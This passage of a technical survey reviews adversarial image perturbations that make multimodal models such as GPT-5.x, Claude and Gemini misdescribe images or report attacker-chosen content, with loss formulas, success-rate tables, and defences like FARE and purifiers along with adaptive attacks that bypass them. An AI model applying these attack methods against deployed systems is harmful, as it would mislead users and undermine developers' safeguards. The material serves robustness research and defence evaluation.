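Neither study tests random noise of the same size as a control, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the attack's direction and how much from degraded image quality. This matters most for questions that depend on fine detail. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, GPT-4o answered 19.4 per cent of questions wrongly when the images were clean. Under eight attacks with one surrogate, its error rate was between 37.6 and 43.0 per cent. The weakest attack caused most of the increase that the strongest did, and random noise might have caused some of it too. The choice of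 attack clearly made a difference for captions, where the three-encoder attacks ranged from 45.7 to 80.0 per cent on GPT-4o.

A medical test also needs a baseline. Zhang and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays, divided evenly among four diagnoses, and GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 per cent of them. They do not report how often it misdiagnosed the clean X-rays, and random guessing among the four diagnoses would be wrong 75 per cent of the time. In one example, GPT-4.1 correctly identified lung opacity in the clean image but confidently diagnosed COVID-19 in the altered one.

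### Making a model report chosen content

Most recent tests on commercial models use targeted attacks, which here try to make the model describe something the attacker has chosen. Instead of pushing the embedding away from the clean image, the attacker pulls it towards the embedding of a target image. With $M$ surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and weights $\omega_m$, the basic objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\omega_m\Big(1-\cos\big(f_m(x+\delta),\,f_m(x_{\text{target}})\big)\Big).$$

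Unlike a plain distance from the clean embedding, this loss normally has a usable gradient at the clean image and gives the attack a definite direction.

The newest tests, from August 2026, cover the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran them with five surrogates and a budget of 16/255 in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack, IAU-FOA, matches groups of patches in the altered image with similar groups in the target image, and varies the image's brightness and colour balance as it runs. The table compares its success rate against each victim with that of MPCAttack, the strongest earlier attack on average, on 1,000 pairs of source and target images.

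| Victim | MPCAttack (%) | IAU-FOA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

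Newer versions were harder to attack in some model families and easier in others. The attack success rate was lower on GPT-5.6 than on GPT-5.5, but higher on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports a higher success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5 per cent) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2 per cent).

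A missing noise control matters less for targeted attacks, because random noise is very unlikely to make a model describe a particular unrelated picture. In the same study, two weak attacks, Chain of Attack and AnyAttack, succeeded on only 0.1 and 0.6 per cent of pairs, averaged over six commercial models, which gives a rough idea of how often this happens by accident. Targeted success is therefore much stronger evidence than untargeted success that the perturbation carries information from the surrogates to the victim.

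The commercial attacks use several surrogates, random changes to the image and a large perturbation budget, so their success does not necessarily contradict Pulfer and colleagues' finding that perturbations rarely transfer between independently trained encoders. They succeed much less often with a smaller budget. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) computed targeted perturbations on eight encoders and tested three budgets.

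| Budget | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| 8/255 | 82 | 46 | At most 5 |
| 16/255 | 97 | 85 | 70 |

The version of their attack in this table, VISTA-Victim, also sends the victim 121 queries per image. It hides parts of the image and uses the victim's replies to decide where to concentrate the perturbation. A second version, VISTA-Proxy, gets this guidance from the open model Qwen3-VL instead, which makes it a pure transfer attack. At 16/255, VISTA-Proxy did nearly as well as VISTA-Victim, succeeding on 93 per cent of pairs for GPT-5, 81 for Gemini and 64 for Claude.

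*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier targeted attacks transfer poorly because they rely on the surrogate's final layer and so overfit the surrogate. Jia and colleagues' ablation suggests that relying on a single embedding of the whole image is a related weakness. Removing patch matching lowered IAU-FOA's average success from 85.5 to 69.2 per cent on a sample of 100 pairs.

### How judges and samples change the result

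In most of these targeted tests, the victim model describes both the altered image and the target image. A second language model then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy set the threshold at 0.3, and Jia and colleagues set it at 0.5. The threshold greatly affects the success rate, as VISTA-Victim's results show.

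| Threshold | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 85 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 59 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 40 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 29 | 7 |

The lenient threshold agrees well with human judgement. Three people who did not know the automated verdicts assessed whether 300 responses to VISTA-Proxy matched the general meaning of the target, even if details were wrong. Their majority decision matched the automated judge's in 93.7 per cent of cases, and they counted 77.7 per cent of attacks as successful, compared with the judge's 79.3 per cent. The attack usually conveys the subject of the target image, but much less often its full content. GPT-5's descriptions included at least one of three target keywords for 91 per cent of VISTA-Victim's images, but all three for only 22 per cent.

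Few attacks succeed at a very strict threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) required a score of 0.9 and found success rates of 3.3 per cent on GPT-5.2, 3.8 on GPT-5.4 and 12.1 on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures may understate the attack's effectiveness, because two accurate descriptions of the same picture might also score below 0.9. Reasoning modes gave no clear protection. With reasoning on, the success rate was 3.3 per cent on GPT-5.4 and 15.0 on Claude Opus 4.6.

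Zhang and colleagues use an automated judge for a different task, deciding whether a caption fits the clean image, and the evidence that it is reliable is weaker. They compared four automated judges on 100 examples, and pairs of judges agreed in 84 to 98 per cent of cases. The judges could still share a bias, and the study did not compare them with people on a large sample.

Small samples can shift the results by more than the gap between rival attacks. Across six commercial models, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5 per cent on 100 image pairs but 75.0 on 1,000. Two earlier attacks, MPCAttack and M-Attack-v2, also fell by about 10 points, which suggests that the smaller sample was easier. The ranking of the three attacks stayed the same. Jia and colleagues had tuned IAU-FOA on samples of 100 pairs using the same commercial models. This tuning probably does not explain the drop, but it gave IAU-FOA feedback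 from the victim models that a pure transfer attacker would not have.

Studies can also disagree about the same attack on the same model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that M-Attack succeeded on 81 per cent of pairs for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jia and colleagues report 30.9 and 42.5 per cent. A more lenient threshold in the first study could explain its higher figure for Gemini but not its lower one for Claude, and the difference for Claude is far too large to be due to chance. The studies used different surrogates and image pairs, and the companies may have changed their models or image processing between the tests, so a success rate on a commercial model applies only to the set-up and date of the test.

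None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Results across earlier versions are too mixed to reliably predict whether these newer models would be easier or harder to attack.

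## Defences tested against embedding-level attacks

A developer who builds on an open encoder can retrain it so that small pixel changes move the embedding less, or alter each input to try to disrupt the perturbation. The developer can also keep the encoder secret, which forces the attacker to use a less suitable surrogate. Most tests of these defences use attacks with a task loss, so they provide only indirect evidence about attacks on embeddings.

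### Adversarial fine-tuning without labels

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, turned the embedding-level attack into a training method for CLIP's image encoder. They call it FARE, for Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings. Let $f_0$ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $f_\phi$ a copy with trainable weights $\phi$. FARE solves

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \lVert f_\phi(x_i+\delta_i)-f_0(x_i)\rVert_2^2.$$

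The inner step runs ten iterations of PGD to find the perturbation that moves the copy's embedding furthest from the original clean embedding. The outer step then adjusts the weights to bring the embedding back. Initially, the two encoders are identical and the inner step is the squared L2 attack on CLIP. Training took two passes over ImageNet without labels and used about 0.2 per cent of the computation of CLIP's original training.

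If the inner maximum for an image is $r^2$, every perturbation within the budget, including no perturbation, leaves the embedding within $r$ of CLIP's original embedding. A small $r$ therefore makes the encoder robust and keeps its clean embeddings close to CLIP's, so a developer can put the hardened encoder into a system such as LLaVA without retraining the other parts.

TeCoA, a 2023 method that Schlarmann and colleagues used as their baseline, trains with labels instead. It compares the image's embedding with text embeddings of the ImageNet class names, and both the attack and the training update use the cross-entropy of the correct class. Schlarmann and colleagues note that training on only the ImageNet classes can distort the embedding's relationship to other texts. They also note that, because TeCoA uses cosine similarity, training can change the embedding's length, on which many multimodal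 models depend.

The next table gives the average zero-shot accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 encoders on 13 datasets that neither method used for training. Zero-shot means the encoder classifies images by comparing them with class names, without training on the dataset.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean (%) | Attack at 2/255 (%) | Attack at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
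| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is that it loses less clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports a similar pattern at 1/255, where FARE had 58.3 per cent clean accuracy and 30.9 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 53.6 and 31.3 for TeCoA.

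Hardening the encoder also protected LLaVA, but only partly. With the original CLIP, an attack at 4/255 reduced LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets from 76.2 to 1.0. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the score fell from 65.0 to 26.3. The defence worked much better against attacks meant to make LLaVA output an exact sentence. In 150 trials of 10,000 steps each, these attacks always succeeded with the original CLIP and never with this FARE encoder. Preventing a particular output is easier than preserving a correct one, because the defence succeeds even if the caption is wrong, as long as it isn't the attacker's sentence.

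### Successors from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods bring text back into training. QT-AFT, from *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), guides training with image captions. AGFT replaces hard labels with the original CLIP's probabilities over a set of texts. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) compares these methods with its own, TRAG, on the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32. The table gives averages over 16 datasets, with the same budget for training and testing.

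| Method | Clean, 2/255 (%) | Robust, 2/255 (%) | Clean, 4/255 (%) | Robust, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.2 | 26.3 | 37.5 | 14.0 |
| FARE | 57.1 | 29.3 | 47.7 | 17.9 |
| QT-AFT | 56.1 | 29.9 | 48.0 | 18.7 |
| AGFT | 56.4 | 33.6 | 49.0 | 21.4 |
| TRAG | 59.6 | 35.1 | 54.6 | 22.2 |

The original CLIP scored 65.6 per cent on clean images and 0.35 per cent under attack at 2/255. The averages include ImageNet, which all the methods used for training and on which TRAG did especially well. Without ImageNet, TRAG's lead over AGFT in robust accuracy at 2/255 falls from 1.5 to 1.0 points.

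TRAG grew out of Cui and colleagues' criticism that FARE's squared-distance loss penalises movement in every direction equally, although some directions matter more for matching images to texts. When a length-1 image embedding moves by $d$, its similarity to text $i$ minus its similarity to text $j$ changes by $(s_i-s_j)\cdot d$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the text embeddings. TRAG replaces $\lVert d\rVert_2^2$ with $d^\top M d$, where $M$ gives more weight to directions in which text embeddings move when the text encoder's input changes slightly. TRAG adds this penalty to an ordinary task loss, so it isn't purely unsupervised.

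All these methods protect best when the attack budget is close to the one used in training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that TeCoA's average accuracy on 14 datasets fell from 17.7 to 4.1 per cent when the attack budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255.

### Attacks with a different loss

FARE trains against a squared L2 attack, but an attacker is free to use a contrastive loss. In principle, this shouldn't matter. If no perturbation within the budget can move the embedding more than $r$, a contrastive attack can't do so either. Schlarmann and colleagues also proved a bound on how far a change in the embedding can alter its cosine similarity to a text. They stated it for clean images, but the same argument covers attacked ones:

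$$\big|\cos(f_\phi(x+\delta),t)-\cos(f_0(x),t)\big| \le \frac{2r}{\lVert f_0(x)\rVert_2}.$$

If the correct text's similarity exceeds every other text's by more than twice the right-hand side, no attack within the budget can change the answer, whatever loss it optimises.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because the true value of $r$ is unknown. Ten steps of PGD give only a lower bound on it, and training reduces it on ImageNet images, which may differ from the images the system later receives. A well-chosen attack may also succeed even when $r$ is small. Suppose an image's embedding has length 1, its similarity to the correct text is 0.02 higher than to the next closest text, and the difference between the two text embeddings has length 0.8. Moving the image embedding by 0.025 along that difference, towards the second text, makes the two similarities equal. A distance attack could miss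 this direction and produce a larger but harmless displacement, so testing only with distance attacks could make the encoder look safer than it is.

The zero-shot tests suggest that hardening an encoder against a distance loss gives substantial protection against a contrastive one, but probably less than training against the contrastive loss directly. Part of the attack on each encoder raised the cross-entropy over text similarities, which has the same form as a contrastive loss with the adversarial image as the anchor and the class names as candidates. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 lost 36 per cent of its zero-shot accuracy under attack at that budget, while TeCoA, which trains against this kind of loss, lost 27 per cent. On ImageNet, FARE lost 38 per cent and TeCoA 22 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because TeCoA also benefits from having trained on the correct ImageNet labels.

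TVA's contrastive loss differs from this one in that it uses embeddings of other video frames as candidates. A direct test would be to harden VideoMAE with FARE's objective, attack it with TVA's loss and with a plain L2 loss, and compare how much each attack degrades the same action detectors.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* presents AdvFLYP, a defence that fine-tunes the encoder on perturbed web images. It computes the perturbations by maximising a contrastive loss between the images and their captions. These perturbations distorted the image embeddings enough to risk damaging the encoder during fine-tuning. Penalising large shifts in the embedding helped to preserve clean accuracy, so contrastive and distance objectives can work together in a defence.

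### Perturbations computed on the original encoder

FARE is very effective against attackers who use the original CLIP as their surrogate. Schlarmann and colleagues computed perturbations at 4/255 on LLaVA with its original encoder, then gave the perturbed images to versions of LLaVA with hardened encoders. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions.

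| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Images attacked on the original CLIP | Images attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 115.5 | 31.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

The transferred perturbations did no visible harm. Scores were slightly higher than on clean images, probably because the attacks used a sample of 500 images and the clean test used the whole dataset. But direct attacks cut the hardened encoders' scores by more than half. Much of the protection in the middle column therefore comes from the attacker using a different encoder, and would disappear if they obtained the hardened one. FARE's weights are public, so an attacker can obtain them easily.

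### Purification and input transformations

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the model. Simple purifiers blur the image or apply JPEG compression. Diffusion purifiers add noise, then use an image-generating model to remove both the noise and, ideally, the perturbation.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested eight purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50 classifier at a perturbation budget of 4/255. They first ran ordinary PGD on the classifier, ignoring the purifier. Their adaptive attack, PGDTransfer, runs gradients through a small diffusion purifier, which serves as a surrogate for the real one, and averages them over five random runs. The table gives error rates for some of the defences on images that the classifier labels correctly without a purifier.

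| Purifier | No attack (%) | Ordinary PGD (%) | PGDTransfer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |

With DiffPure and ContrastDiff, error rates under ordinary PGD were close to those on clean images. But PGDTransfer fooled the classifier behind them in more than half of cases, without using gradients from either purifier. Across all eight purifiers, the average error rate rose from 16.5 per cent under ordinary PGD to 79.5 per cent under PGDTransfer. These attacks targeted labels, and the attacker had the exact classifier, so an embedding attack on an unknown system might do less damage. The results still show that a purifier's success against an attack that doesn't account for it is weak evidence of its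 security.

Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison for action detection. They altered the videos by jittering their timing, dropping frames, smoothing and resampling. They then repeated the test with an attacker who averaged gradients over such random changes while computing the perturbation, a technique called expectation over transformation. The table gives the detectors' mean mAP on THUMOS14.

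| Attack | No augmentation | Fixed augmentation | Attack accounts for augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 9.9 | 20.1 | 15.4 |
| TVA with MI-FGSM | 1.2 | 13.1 | 10.1 |

Augmentation helped, but the detectors still performed far below their clean average of about 51 per cent. TVA lowered their scores more without accounting for the augmentation than MI-FGSM did when accounting for it. Lu and colleagues don't report the detectors' scores on clean videos with the same augmentation, so some of the remaining loss could come from the augmentation.

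Fixed augmentation helped AdaTAD, the detector with a fine-tuned encoder, the most. AdaTAD's mAP under TVA rose from 4.1 to 24.7 per cent, while the three frozen-encoder detectors gained between 7 and 11 points. This may be because the perturbation already matched AdaTAD's encoder less well, so further changes to the input disrupted the perturbation more easily. When the attack accounted for augmentation, AdaTAD's mAP fell to 18.9 per cent.

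Some defences add their own perturbation to the image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses the encoder at test time to compute one that counteracts the attack. The gain in robustness was smaller for adversarially fine-tuned encoders than for the original CLIP, and smaller for TeCoA than for FARE. The paper attributes the difference to fine-tuning, which makes the encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes. The counterattack depends on the same sensitivity as the attack, so its gains don't simply add to those from fine-tuning.

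### Keeping the encoder or the defence secret

An attacker benefits from knowing whether a model is defended. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine transfer attacks across 181 image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the momentum-based attack VNI-FGSM raised the error rate of defended models by 3.4 percentage points when the surrogate was undefended and by 17.2 points when the surrogate was defended.

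Even so, disclosing that a model is defended did very little harm. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the attacker and the developer each choose a defended or undefended model. These were the victim's error rates under VNI-FGSM on ImageNet.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended victim (%) | Defended victim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 34.8 | 36.4 |

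If the developer announces a defended model, the attacker chooses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4 per cent. If the developer keeps the choice secret, the best strategy is to use the undefended model 22 per cent of the time to keep the attacker unsure which surrogate to use, which gives an expected error rate of 36.1 per cent. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, disclosure raised the error rate by at most 1.04 percentage points, and in 7 of the 18 cases it made no difference. A defended model is usually the better choice, so an attacker can guess that the developer has one.

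The game covers only whether a model is defended. Keeping a system's encoder secret could matter more, as Zhang and colleagues' attack on LLaVA was far less successful when the surrogate was DINOv2 instead of the matching CLIP encoder. But developers mostly choose from a few popular open encoders, and an attacker can use several at once.

Further fine-tuning on private data can also make the public encoder a worse surrogate, though LoRA gave much less protection than full fine-tuning in Pulfer and colleagues' tests. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to make the encoder less sensitive to perturbations, so the developer still has to keep the new weights secret. Adversarial fine-tuning provides some protection even if the weights leak.

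### Weaknesses that hardened models share

Hardened encoders may share their remaining weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues put four image encoders into the same LLaVA system and computed perturbations at 4/255 on each version. SimCLIP is another method that hardens CLIP without labels. The table shows how often the attacks changed correct answers to wrong ones.

| Perturbation computed with | CLIP (%) | FARE (%) | TeCoA (%) | SimCLIP (%) |
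|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

Perturbations computed on FARE were 91 per cent as effective against SimCLIP as a direct attack, and about half as effective against TeCoA. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives limited protection to an encoder hardened with a published method, because an attacker can use a public encoder hardened in a similar way. The absolute success rates are low, partly because the attack was fairly weak, succeeding on only 35 per cent of questions even with the original CLIP. The systems also shared a projector and language model, and the attack used the answer loss, so the result may not fully apply to attacks on embeddings alone.

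Shared weaknesses also limit the value of switching between defences at random. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing unrelated defences might improve security, but the eight purifiers were too similar for this to help. Under PGDTransfer, choosing one at random for each image would give an average error rate of 79.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for always using ContrastDiff.

Publishing a hardened encoder helps other developers protect their systems but gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking those systems. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that, at the large budget of 16/255, adversarially trained classifiers kept 48.1 per cent accuracy against perturbations from standard models but only 13.2 per cent against those from other adversarially trained models. The risk is smaller at lower budgets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that PGD perturbations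 at 4/255 transferred between robust classifiers in only 5.8 per cent of cases on average.

### Protection from surrogate overfitting

Surrogate overfitting gives even undefended models some protection. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The perturbations fooled ResNet-50 on every image, but they fooled three other undefended classifiers on an average of only 6.2 per cent of images.

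This protection depends on the attacker's choice of attack, surrogate and budget, which the developer can't control. With the same surrogate and budget, the stronger attack OPS fooled the other three classifiers on 71.9 per cent of images. Plain PGD had a 78.5 per cent success rate against four undefended classifiers when the surrogate was an adversarially trained Swin transformer. At a budget of 4/255, OPS with ResNet-50 as the surrogate had a success rate of only 14.3 per cent, so some of the success at 16/255 may come from general damage to the image. A system that uses an open encoder with its weights unchanged doesn't get this protection for its embeddings.

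Overfitting can also make a defence look better than it is. Many evaluations of transfer attacks use only undefended surrogates, and perturbations made on these work poorly against defended models. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the strongest attack using an undefended surrogate added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate of defended models, about a quarter of what the best attack achieved with a defended surrogate. To measure how well a defended encoder resists attack, a developer therefore needs to attack it both directly and with surrogates defended in the same way.
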